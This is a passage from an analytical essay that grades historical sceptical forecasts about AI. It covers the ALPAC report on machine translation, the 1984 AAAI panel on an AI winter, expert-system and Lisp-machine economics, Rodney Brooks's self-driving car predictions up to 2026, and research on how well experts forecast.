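ALPAC made two assumptions that favoured human translators. It assumed that machine output took twice as long to read, but in a physics test it cited elsewhere, readers were only 21 percent slower, which would raise the break-even point to 83 readers. It also assumed that every copy had a reader, although the same report complained that agencies were translating material nobody had asked for. By ALPAC's own formula, machine translation of a paper with five readers costs about $10 less per 1,000 words. The committee's rejection of uncorrected output therefore depended partly on its view of the quality, and it called using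 such output "regressive and unkind to readers".

ALPAC's stronger argument was that the translation market was too small for even a program that worked well to save much. Americans spent roughly $22 million a year on translation, $13 million of it government money. JPRS had 4,000 translators under contract and needed only about 300 of them in an average month. Federal agencies had spent about $20 million over ten years trying to automate an industry that already had too many workers.

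### Grading the 1984 panel

McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues' *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985) is the transcript of a panel at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas. Roger Schank was on the panel, but Marvin Minsky was not. Minsky's name comes up once, when the journalist Mitchell Waldrop recalls that both men had attended a seminar organised by Isaac Asimov earlier that week. The transcript does not support the claim, often made in popular histories, that Minsky and Schank jointly warned the business world of an AI winter at the conference.

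Minsky did speak at the conference. INPUT's *Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985), a report for corporate computing departments, quotes him as saying AI had been "shockingly deficient in developing theories of machine learning". He was criticizing research rather than forecasting business. Later writers may have merged his remarks with Schank's.

The panellists disagreed with one another, and each of them got something different right.

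**Drew McDermott**, who chaired the panel, gave the best description of the winter but the worst forecast of whether it would happen. In his five-year worst case, companies failed, funding vanished, and researchers renamed their projects to hide the connection with AI. He did not think this very likely, "nor even a milder version of it", but a milder version is roughly what happened. If "not very likely" meant a 20 percent chance, his Brier score for the milder version is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50 percent.

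Roger Schank of Yale came closest to predicting a winter outright. When a former student asked him whether doomsday was coming, he said yes. He thought the press was irrelevant and the danger would come through big business. Companies such as Xerox, Exxon and Texas Instruments were setting up AI groups, often with people who had only read a book on the subject. Schank predicted that these groups would produce less than their employers expected, and that company presidents would then complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense that they had spent millions on AI and had nothing to show for it.

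The first half of this chain held up well. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) reports that major companies had reduced or ended their commitment to expert systems by the mid-1990s. The second half has little support. The usual explanations for DARPA's retreat are disappointing projects, a sceptical new office head and budget cuts, not complaints from company presidents. Schank also gave no date, although he told a businessman in the audience that he would like to check on the man's AI group in two years.

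Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA, made the most accurate forecast about companies. He expected a shakeout "in the not too distant future" among both AI machine makers and expert-system firms, and it began about three years later. He also expected government funding to hold steady or grow. Nearly all the computing projects he had reviewed for the Navy ran into trouble, but he had seen the government keep buying because enough of them succeeded.

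Ohlander's record on government funding is mixed. Federal funding for AI was still rising in 1988, but by then DARPA had given up on its autonomous vehicle and was shifting its attention elsewhere. An audience member reminded him that DARPA had cut its speech research in the 1970s and asked if the same could happen again. Ohlander put the chances at "nil". If he meant speech recognition, he was right, since DARPA kept funding it. But he seems to have been talking about AI in general, and his main evidence was the DARPA director's enthusiasm. Much could change under a new director, as it had when Heilmeier arrived in 1975.

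**B. Chandrasekaran** of Ohio State expected an "AI dusk" rather than a winter, with the bubble shrinking instead of bursting. He thought useful products would be about 10 percent AI and 90 percent other software. He was too optimistic about the vendors but largely right about the technology, much of which ended up inside ordinary programs. He later complained that the magazine had garbled his remarks, so his exact wording deserves less weight than the other speakers'.

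**John McDermott** of Carnegie Mellon, who had built DEC's XCON, doubted that disappointment would cost the field its funding. He argued that people would become better informed and carry on if they had overestimated what the systems could do, how easily a novice could build one, how many projects would succeed or how accurate the programs would be. He correctly expected many more working systems within a few years, but he underestimated how many customers would leave once they were better informed.

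During the discussion, someone asked for examples of expert systems, apart from XCON, that companies were using successfully. John McDermott named several, but said he did not know how much those outside DEC were used or how much money they saved. An investor listening to him would have learned that one of the best-informed people in the field could estimate the value of very few products besides his own.

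The weakest parts of both Schank's and Ohlander's forecasts involved the Pentagon. They did much better on the companies, where each identified a specific weakness. Schank saw that the new corporate groups lacked trained people, and Ohlander saw that the industry was growing rapidly with "no underlying engineering support".

### Why expert systems were expensive to keep

In a report two years before the bust, INPUT identified the main expense, maintenance. It warned that the systems already needed "excessive maintenance" to perform acceptably, and told managers to start with a problem that was not critical. It also said that buyers should expect high costs for both machines and staff, and might unknowingly end up with a system that did not work.

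INPUT's forecast was less precise than its advice. INPUT expected expert systems to go through what it called the Lovelace cycle, after Ada Lovelace's remark that people first overrate a new technology and then undervalue it. It was certain the cycle would happen but could not say how far it had progressed. It also admitted that it had reached its conclusions "intuitively".

XCON shows why maintenance was such a burden, although it probably saved DEC more than it cost. Before DEC had it, technical editors checked customers' orders for missing or incompatible parts, and the work had become a bottleneck. By 1986 the program had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. The same page gives savings of $25 million a year, well below the more than $40 million that DEC claimed for XCON and a related system together.

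DEC's product range kept changing, so XCON's rules had to change too. Rules in such a system interact, and a new one can alter what the old ones do. Middlesex University notes that DEC had to pay for expensive rewriting to get the system working again. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* cites a 1987 conference paper by XCON's maintainers on the problems of "a very large rulebase".

Suppose each of the 59 technical staff who looked after DEC's expert systems in 1989 cost the company $150,000 a year, including overheads. The total would be

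59 × $150,000 ≈ $8.9 million

or 22 percent of the higher savings figure and 35 percent of the lower one. DEC could afford this because it processed so many orders. The work of maintaining rules depends mainly on how many there are and how often the facts behind them change, not on how often anyone uses them. A company with equally complicated products but a tenth of DEC's orders might save $2.5 million to $4 million a year and still need most of the 59 people. It would lose money on a program that worked just as well as XCON.

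Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that few companies could sustain such an investment, especially since a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages. Customers had bought software to replace scarce experts, then found that they needed AI specialists, who were also scarce, to maintain it.

But cost was not the only reason companies abandoned expert systems. Gill followed up early systems and found that most fell into disuse between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. The abandoned systems had generally met their technical and economic goals. Gill blames management for their abandonment: users did not accept the systems, developers left, companies handled the move from development to maintenance badly, or their priorities changed.

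This is a problem for forecasters who rely on *deployment economics* alone. A system can save more than it costs, but the savings end if the only two people who understand its rules resign. Schank's worry about who was staffing the corporate AI groups was closer to Gill's explanation than any cost estimate would have been.

### Why databases thrived and expert-system tools did not

Many expert-system companies sold shells, which were programs for reasoning with rules that came without any rules. Haigh compares them with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both technologies started as bold ideas that many people thought impractical. Laboratories built impressive prototypes of each, the inventors of both won Turing Awards, and start-ups with close links to universities brought them to market. Oracle, which sells databases, became one of the world's most successful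 companies, while the main expert-system vendors have all disappeared.

A database is also sold empty, so emptiness alone cannot explain the difference. Customers could fill a database with records they already had, such as orders, payrolls and stock lists. To fill a shell, they had to extract knowledge from their specialists, who had often never written it down. Senator (2026) writes in *Implications for AI Research* that this extraction was the main cost of an expert system, and that customers wanted products that already contained knowledge of their industry. A vendor who offered such products would have had to pay for the extraction again for every industry.

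Senator adds that some systems automated too small a part of the job. Doctors spend only a little of their day on diagnosis, so even an excellent diagnostic program would not save them much time. Anyone could have checked this in 1984 without knowing how a rule-based program worked.

Rule processing survived as a feature of other software, including Oracle's databases. An investor who predicted that companies would find rules useful would have been right, but could still have lost everything by buying shares in a company that sold shells.

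### The collapse of the Lisp machine

Lisp machines failed for a different reason. Symbolics, Lisp Machine Incorporated and Texas Instruments built workstations with processors designed to run Lisp efficiently. The machines had excellent programming tools, but companies such as Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to far more customers.

The number of customers matters because designing a processor costs about the same however many machines the company sells. Suppose the design costs $50 million. That adds $10,000 to the price of each machine if the company sells 5,000, but only $500 if it sells 100,000. The company with more customers can therefore charge less, or spend more on the next design. Sun said that AI brought in about 5 percent of its revenue, according to Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now* (1990). The other 95 percent came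 from customers who had no interest in AI but helped to pay for better machines.

Customers could switch from Lisp workstations to other computers without giving up Lisp. By the start of 1990 the company Lucid sold a version of the language for computers from Sun, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and others, and the best-selling Lisp tool for building expert systems was written in that version. Cutter Information Corp. estimated that Lisp workstations still made up a fifth of the hardware used for expert systems, but that customers had bought most of them before 1989. It expected their use to decline steadily.

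A forecaster could have predicted this collapse while believing that AI was about to succeed. More successful AI programs would have increased the demand for computers, but not necessarily for computers that ran only one language especially well. Ohlander's prediction of a shakeout among machine makers was of this kind. The collapse is very weak evidence about the limits of AI programs, although histories often treat it as the start of the winter.

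### When the business forecasters were wrong

Cutter Information Corp. published a monthly newsletter about expert systems and had better information about sales than almost anyone. Its forecasts for 1989 were still much too high.

| Type of expert-system tool | Sold in 1988 | Forecast for 1989 | Sold in 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized tools for PCs and workstations | 3,500 | 7,000 | 4,500 |
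| Mainframe tools | 175 | 400 | 237 |

The figures are estimates, and the newsletter warned that it did not believe any specific number was correct. Vendors that used to share their results readily had become reluctant to do so, partly because several of them had a worse year than they expected. The newsletter still said that the market was in its best shape for three years, and that 1991 and 1992 promised to be even better than 1990. The whole market had once looked likely to reach $4 billion but turned out to be about a tenth of that or less, according to Gill.

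Pessimists could misread the same market by assuming that customers left when several vendors went out of business in 1987 and 1988. Sales of both types of tool grew in 1989, and revenue from mainframe tools doubled from $11 million to $22 million. Customers were buying from other vendors, mainly those whose products ran on computers the customers already owned. Cutter Information Corp. counted several hundred working systems of medium or large size and several thousand smaller ones.

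ALPAC's business mistake is the most instructive because its arithmetic was mostly sound. The committee assumed that demand for translation would stay about the same, even though one government programme received five times as many requests as it could handle. It dismissed this evidence of unmet demand on the grounds that "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable". Decades later, free translation of web pages became one of the most common uses of machine translation, mostly for text that nobody would have paid a person to translate. Hutchins's *Machine Translation over Fifty Years* lists email and web pages among the later targets of research.

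Commercial demand returned earlier than that. Church (1991) reported that several companies were selling translation systems for less than $100,000 and that the technology was beginning to find real commercial uses. Some customers had never shared ALPAC's view that human correction was a mark of failure. Slocum (1985) pointed out that editors at the German company Siemens corrected even the translations of internal messages, so banning such revision would "prove" that good human translation was impossible too. Slocum added that Bar-Hillel eventually gave up his strong opposition to machine translation and accepted that users had to decide what quality they needed.

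Readers also took ALPAC's price comparison as a judgment on what machines could ever do. Hutchins writes that the report gave the public and other scientists the message that machine translation was hopeless, and that for years it was almost shameful to be interested in it. But ALPAC had admitted that nobody could rule out a sudden success, though it thought one very unlikely, and had recommended continued support for research on language as a science.

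Later readers could have used its formula to decide when to change their minds. When machine translation costs more overall, it is only because people take longer to read the output. As the output gets easier to read, T<sub>M</sub> approaches T<sub>H</sub> and the break-even number of readers rises. Once the two times are equal, the translation that is cheaper to produce is cheaper overall, however many people read it. Anyone who had remeasured reading times every few years would have seen the economic case against machine translation weaken as the programs improved.

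## How did sceptical predictions about self-driving cars turn out?

Self-driving cars are probably the best-documented test of sceptical forecasts in AI. From about 2015, car makers and technology companies announced when they would offer rides in driverless cars, usually naming a year. Several well-informed sceptics said the dates were too early, and one of them, Rodney Brooks, published his own. Enough of these dates have passed to compare the companies' forecasts with the sceptics'.

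### The promises and the doubts

A robotaxi is a taxi that carries passengers with no driver on board. Four of the best-known promises about them were these:

| Company | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride service in 2021 | Ford gave up on its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars to provide most of its rides within five years | People were still driving nearly all its cars in 2021 |
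| General Motors (GM), November 2017 | A robotaxi service in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise was selling rides in San Francisco by 2023, but GM closed it in December 2024 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | A million robotaxis on the road by the end of 2020 | None by then; about 30 cars in Austin in 2025, each with a Tesla employee in the front seat |

In 2017 Brooks collected about twenty predictions by executives of when self-driving cars would arrive. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reports that eighteen had come due by the end of 2025 and that the companies had not met any of them, even late. His totals vary. Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, counted 23 predictions, 17 of them already due. He also graded the predictions himself and did not count cars that get remote human help as self-driving. Even a more generous grader would find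 that the companies missed nearly all their dates.

Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studied automation at Duke University, told a US Senate committee in March 2016 that self-driving cars were not ready for widespread use. She named several problems, including bad weather and the hand signals of traffic police. Steven Shladover, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in *Scientific American* that year that cars able to drive in every situation would not arrive until about 2075. Brooks published his list, *My Dated Predictions*, on 1 January 2018. He started from the idea that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after the first successful demonstration.

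The sceptics did much better than the companies, but that was easy, because anyone who assumed that every company would miss its date would have been right about every promise on Brooks's list without knowing anything about cars. Cummings was describing the technology of 2016 and did not say when it would be ready, and Shladover's date is still almost fifty years away. A more informative test is whether the sceptics knew roughly how late the cars would be, and why.

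### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs by far the largest American robotaxi service. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

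The best figures come from California, where companies must report to a state regulator. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier. But Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months from May after several safety incidents, and it gave 3 percent fewer rides in the third quarter than in the second. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles in California that quarter, compared with the nearly 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year.

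Waymo has few competitors. Amazon's Zoox covers small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 Tesla's robotaxis still had an employee on board or in a car following them.

### Rare events

A self-driving car can handle ordinary traffic for months and still be more dangerous than a human driver, because people seldom have serious crashes. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven, which is one death every 92 million miles, or about three million hours at 30 miles an hour. A half-hour demonstration ride is therefore almost no evidence of how likely the car is to cause a death.

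Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, worked out how much test driving would be enough. If the chance of a death in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)<sup>n</sup>. To be 95 percent confident that a fleet's death rate is no higher than F, a company must drive so far without a death that a fleet with that rate would have had only a 5 percent chance of managing it:

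(1 − F)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

With the human death rate, this gives

n ≈ 3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. If one person died along the way, the target would rise to about 435 million miles. If the fleet's true death rate were 20 percent lower than that of human drivers, a company would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same hundred cars, to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the fleet was safer. Driverless Future, a website about the industry, counts fatal crashes rather than deaths, which raises the 275 million miles to 291 million.

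Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test driving before releasing them, but they did not predict when robotaxis would arrive. Waymo and Cruise began carrying paying passengers without that proof. Kalra and Paddock had allowed for this by recommending pilot programmes. Anyone who read their report's figure of 275 million miles as a forecast of delay was assuming that regulators would require the proof first.

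A larger fleet also covers the necessary miles sooner. At its recent pace in California, Waymo drives 275 million miles in about two years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20 percent improvement in the injury rate, and Waymo drives that far in California in less than 15 months. The comparison is still imperfect because the national death rate includes motorcycles and country roads. Waymo also keeps changing its software, so miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

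Rare situations delay robotaxis even when nobody gets hurt. Brooks (2025) describes a ride in which his Waymo pulled in behind a parked truck surrounded by green traffic cones and waited for a long time. He suspects it would have handled orange cones better. Engineers can fix the problem with green cones, but a city has thousands of such oddities, each too rare to appear in a short test.

### Remote help, cost and liability

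Companies handle many of these situations by having the car request advice from a person, who looks at images from its cameras and sends an instruction such as "go around the truck". The car continues to steer and brake itself.

For Brooks, the need for human help undermined the reason for building robotaxis, which was to run a taxi service without paying drivers. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per car and that they stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive replied that cars got remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time, that many requests resolved themselves before anyone looked, and that the staffing figure probably included people who cleaned and charged the cars. Brooks (2024), who had taken almost forty rides with Cruise, was embarrassed to have believed that the cars were driving themselves.

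He later made the rate of human intervention his main test of whether the business could succeed. Hubbard's figures make it possible to see why the rate matters. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, or once every 206 miles. Suppose each case takes five minutes of a worker's time and an hour costs $40, so that helping a car once costs $3.33. Waymo needs help about four times per 100 rides, so the cost is

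0.04 × $3.33 ≈ $0.13 per ride

In January 2025 Brooks cited reports that people stepped in to help every one to two miles. Waymo's cars drive about 8.2 miles per ride, including the distance they travel empty, so at that rate help would cost between $14 and $27 per ride, which would ruin most taxi businesses. Brooks was right to look at how often people step in, but his figure seems far too high. The California count covers only stops, so it may leave out quick confirmations, but it would have to miss almost all the help people give for the true rate to be close to his.

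An average also doesn't show how bad the worst days are. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Unlike a taxi firm with a driver in every car, a company that shares a few helpers among a thousand cars must pay for spare staff or accept occasional traffic jams.

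Empty driving probably costs Waymo more than remote help does. In the third quarter, 47.9 percent of its miles in California had no passenger, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Waymo therefore drove 1.92 miles for each mile with a passenger, up from 1.70. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was using cars to prepare for new areas. Human taxi drivers also travel empty between customers, so these figures do not show that the business will fail. It is too early to judge Brooks's forecast in January 2023 that self-driving taxis were "decades away from profitability", reported in Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023).

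Liability was another common reason for doubt. Cringely (2019), in *prediction 4 self driving cars wont happen this year*, argued that the industry would struggle with it for years. He recalled that Caterpillar had developed a self-driving harvester in the 1990s, but its lawyers would not let the company sell it. Cringely was right that self-driving cars would not arrive in 2019, but liability did not keep robotaxis off the road. The three companies that have run them without staff on board in American cities each had a very large owner that could pay for lawsuits.

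A single crash could still be disastrous. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her, then tried to pull off the road and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit that month, and Cruise laid off 900 of its 3,800 employees in December. A year later GM shut the service down after spending about $10 billion on it, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand.

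### Brooks's list, line by line

Brooks wrote most of his predictions in the form "no earlier than" a given date, so those predictions remain unresolved until that date unless the event happens first. Twelve of the 18 lines in his table on cars are about driverless vehicles.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | Right, but nobody was building one |
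| A lane where such cars communicate and drive faster and closer together | 2024 | Right, for the same reason |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Right, though Waymo had a small service in a Phoenix suburb |
| Taxi services in ten major cities, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Right |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Almost certainly right |
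| Driverless package delivery in a small part of a major city | 2023 | Disputable, because Nuro's driverless vehicles were delivering pizzas in Houston in 2021 |
| A profitable garage where cars park themselves | 2023 | Right, but few people were trying |
| Driverless taxis with any pick-up and drop-off point, in part of a major city | 2032 | Wrong by about eight years |
| Driverless taxis on all streets of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Open |
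| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a large area | 2027, but by 2031 | First date nearly safe, second in danger |
| Most US cities do this in most of their downtown | 2045 | Open |
| An accident in which a car has to apply a rule about whom to save | 2050 | Open |

The other six lines concern flying cars, electric cars and an underground transport system, and only one is close to its date. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of US car sales before 2027, and people called him a pessimist for it. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent.

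Brooks's predictions about ten and fifty cities are the most impressive, because he made them when executives expected robotaxis everywhere by the early 2020s. Waymo operated in three cities at the end of 2024 and five at the end of 2025, and passed ten during 2026. Brooks's exact wording requires that people drive the cars at other times, and nobody drives Waymo's that way, so by that wording even the ten-city service does not exist. Without that condition, the ten-city date he chose seven years ahead was only about a year too early.

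Waymo would have to expand much faster to reach fifty cities by the end of 2027. It added nine in roughly the first eight months of 2026, and at that pace it would have about 32 by then. Brooks has already marked as correct his prediction that Waymo would fall short. He reasoned that it would reach ten cities in 2026 and could not then expand fivefold in a year, but it had 14 by September. His prediction will probably hold even though he underestimated Waymo's progress.

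Brooks's predictions about special lanes and self-parking garages deserve less credit. He thought both were feasible and expected the industry to start with them. Instead, companies tried to replace human drivers on ordinary roads, and work on special infrastructure mostly stopped. In 2022 he asked whether he deserved any credit for predicting that something would not happen when nobody was working on it.

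The same assumption explains why Brooks misjudged which abilities would come first, his one clear mistake. He thought robotaxis would begin with fixed stops, like buses, and need at least another eleven years before they could pick people up wherever they wanted. Waymo largely skipped the fixed-stop stage. Brooks did judge the pace of expansion well.

### "Hemming and hawing"

In January 2025 Brooks conceded that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" the one he had described in his 2032 prediction, eight years early. Instead of marking the prediction wrong, he put it in a new category called "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened much earlier than he predicted but are not what the companies had promised. His reasons were that people still help the cars remotely and that Waymo is less flexible than a human driver about where it stops, often dropping him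 half a block from his house.

Some readers accused Brooks of changing his criteria after making his predictions. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), an online discussion of his results, one commenter complained that his standard was so vague that Waymo could probably never meet it. The commenter had heard that people stepped in only once every 100 miles or more, which fits the later California figures better than Brooks's estimate does.

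Brooks has a partial defence, because he ruled out remote operation long before Waymo's success in San Francisco. In a note dated 1 January 2019, he wrote that truly driverless meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". But he wrote this a year after the prediction, and he himself explains that Waymo's staff give advice rather than operate the car. His original comment beside the 2032 prediction also set a different test, matching what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do, and a passenger who orders a Waymo gets very nearly that.

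Brooks has also applied his standard for "driverless" inconsistently. In mid-2026 he agreed to count services with remote help towards his fifty-city prediction, a generous concession that made the prediction easier to refute, though he still expected to be right. If Waymo's service counts as driverless there, it should count for his 2032 prediction too. By that definition, Brooks made one large mistake in an otherwise very good list. He avoids that mistake only under a stricter definition, which excludes more than 1.5 million rides a month with nobody in the driver's seat.

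Brooks's complaint that the companies promised cars that needed no help, and said little about the people who were giving it, is still reasonable. A reader could accept this and still judge the 2032 prediction wrong, because a prediction about a taxi service can fail even if the service works differently from what the companies advertised.

### From cars to AI as a whole

In May 2018 Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, published a widely read blog post called *AI Winter Is Well on Its Way*. He argued that companies had oversold deep learning, and his most important evidence was that self-driving cars, its most prominent application, were failing. Two months earlier an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. Piekniewski wrote that an AI winter, like a stock market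 crash, was almost certain to happen, but that no one could predict when.

He was largely right about the cars. Ford and GM later abandoned robotaxis after spending billions, so that industry had something like its own winter. But no general AI winter followed. Two weeks after his post, OpenAI published the first of the GPT language models that led to ChatGPT.

His inference failed because self-driving cars were unrepresentative of what deep learning could do. Rare mistakes have worse consequences in driving than in almost any other use of AI, and nobody can undo a crash. Someone who asks a language model for a paragraph or a piece of code can check the result and ask again. A writing assistant that fails one time in twenty may therefore be useful, while a taxi that failed that often would be unusable. Companies can also offer a language model to millions of people at once, without having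 to get permission and maintain a fleet in every city.

Brooks's forecasts about AI have a more mixed record than his forecasts about cars. He predicted that a chatbot that kept track of long-term context and avoided repetitive patterns would reach the laboratory no earlier than 2023 and the public in 2025. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and in 2024 OpenAI gave it a memory that lasted between conversations, so his dates were only slightly late.

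Brooks also predicted that the "next big thing" in AI *beyond deep learning* would emerge between 2023 and 2027, based on already published research. In January 2024 he claimed success, naming large language models as the next big thing and a 2017 paper on the transformer, the network design they use, as the research. The dates fit very well, but language models are a form of deep learning. In 2022 Brooks had noted that transformers and the other candidates all seemed to be derivatives of deep learning, and wrote that he would probably have to give himself "a bad grade" if nothing else turned up. By that standard, his prediction has not come true, although it has until the end of 2027.

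In 2022 he had also written that large language models had some merit but were not as important as people imagined. According to Slashdot, a year later he expected their novelty to wear off as people found it hard to build real products with them. By January 2026 he was praising the rapid progress of AI programming assistants, which he called a high-impact but narrow use.

In the January 2024 scorecard, Brooks described the troubles at Cruise, the closure of a company that had promised to send passengers through vacuum tubes, and signs that enthusiasm for language models had peaked. He ended with his broadest warning, that another AI winter might be "just around the corner". "Get your thick coats now," he wrote. The Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) repeated the warning and presented him as a corrective to the industry's promises.

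No AI winter came in the next two years. Reasoning models arrived within months, and private investment in AI rose. Brooks had said only that there "may" be a winter, which was a weak forecast, and if he meant anything definite by it, he was wrong. His predictions about cars drew on decades of building robots and named particular steps, such as running a service in a certain number of cities. He gave no such steps or date for the winter, and he did not explain why trouble with robotaxis would make people stop paying for language models.

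## Did AI researchers predict stagnation better than outsiders?

Comparisons of forecasts by insiders and outsiders have found little sign that people who build AI systems predict better, even though they know the most about those systems. But most of these comparisons covered forecasts of when AI would arrive or how fast it would improve, which bear only indirectly on predictions of a stall. Brooks had spent decades building robots, which helped him forecast robotaxis but not an AI winter. Lighthill was largely right about general-purpose search, though he had never worked on AI.

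### When experts said AI would arrive

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched for published predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012 and found 257, of which 95 gave a date for machines that could match human thinking. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of these to a single median date. When dates after 2100 are left out, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 years for everyone else (results summarised in Armstrong et al., 2014). If the dates followed a bell curve, two experts picked at random would have disagreed by about 29 years on average.

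More than a third of the forecasters expected AI to arrive 15 to 25 years after they made their predictions. This pattern appeared among experts, non-experts, and forecasters whose predicted dates had already passed.

These figures measure how much the forecasters disagreed, not how wrong they were. The database also includes only people who chose to publish a date, and Armstrong and colleagues suspected that such people differ from the rest of their field. Their only evidence was the 1972 survey of computer scientists, many of whom expected a long wait.

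Someone who expected human-level AI in fifty years might have imagined steady progress or two long stalls along the way, so a late date doesn't count as a prediction of stagnation. An early date does imply that no long stall will come first, so the experts and non-experts whose early dates passed without human-level AI had failed to foresee a delay.

### Why feedback matters

Armstrong and colleagues had expected experts to do badly. They cite the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that the quality of expert judgment depends mainly on the task. Several of the task conditions he identified apply to predictions of AI stagnation.

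| Experts judge well when | Experts judge badly when | Predicting an AI stall |
|---|---|---|
| They get feedback | They get none | The answer comes years later, if at all |
| The task repeats | The task is unique | Histories usually name only four slowdowns |
| They are judging things | They are judging behaviour | Much depends on funders and customers |
| The thing they judge stays the same | It keeps changing | The leading method has changed several times |
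| They can split the problem into parts | They cannot | Partly possible, for example into method and substitute |

Feedback matters most to expert performance, which Armstrong and colleagues write drops precipitously when feedback is late or missing. A researcher who trains a neural network usually learns within days or weeks whether it works, but may see only one or two AI winters in a career. AI researchers therefore get plenty of practice judging whether a program will work, but almost none judging whether their field is about to stall. This fits the record of Minsky and Papert, who understood the simple perceptron extremely well but guessed badly about what other people would discover.

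Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish "grind", which needs only work and money, from "insight", which needs a new idea. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but nobody can say when a new idea will arrive. Armstrong and colleagues' example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem still unsolved in 2014. A method's stall often ends when somebody has a new idea, so even the best-informed researcher has little basis for predicting how long it will last.

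Feedback also doesn't help a forecaster who disregards it. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published predictions for 2009. Nine volunteers later checked 172 of them, and 42 percent of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned scored him at 102 out of 108. Armstrong and colleagues considered 42 percent impressive for such specific claims, but mostly credited his method of extending steady exponential trends in computing, which anyone could have done without his industry experience.

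### Dartmouth and Dreyfus

In 1955, McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM proposed the summer conference at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for people and improve themselves. They thought ten carefully chosen scientists could make a significant advance on at least one of these goals in a summer.

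A reader in 1955 had good reasons to believe the Dartmouth organisers. Some of them had built working machines and knew from experience what computers could do. They divided the problem into parts and knew that exhaustive search was inefficient. Ten years later, Dreyfus predicted that the optimism would fade. He was a philosopher with no background in AI, and he compared the field to alchemy. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the organisers should, by all reasonable measures, have been much more reliable than Dreyfus, but that the opposite happened.

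But this comparison covers only two famous cases. Taube was also an outsider, and his argument from Gödel's theorem failed. Armstrong and colleagues warn that outsiders are usually wrong, so it would have been a mistake to believe Dreyfus *because* he was an outsider. They suggest judging an outsider's argument without knowing who wrote it. If that is impossible, readers can imagine it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and see whether it becomes more or less convincing.

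Comparing insiders with outsiders also mixes up who was speaking with what they were claiming. The Dartmouth organisers were hopeful about almost every part of intelligence, while Dreyfus was most accurate when he criticised methods already in use. Three of the organisers, still insiders, did much better later, when they made narrower claims about the limits of particular methods. Shannon doubted that imitating neurons would soon produce much, Minsky proved theorems about perceptrons, and McCarthy explained why expert systems were brittle.

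### Experts with one big idea

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that their way of thinking mattered more than their credentials or politics. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea. The hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialities. Armstrong and colleagues cite the book when they list less theoretical rigidity as a sign of a reliable forecaster.

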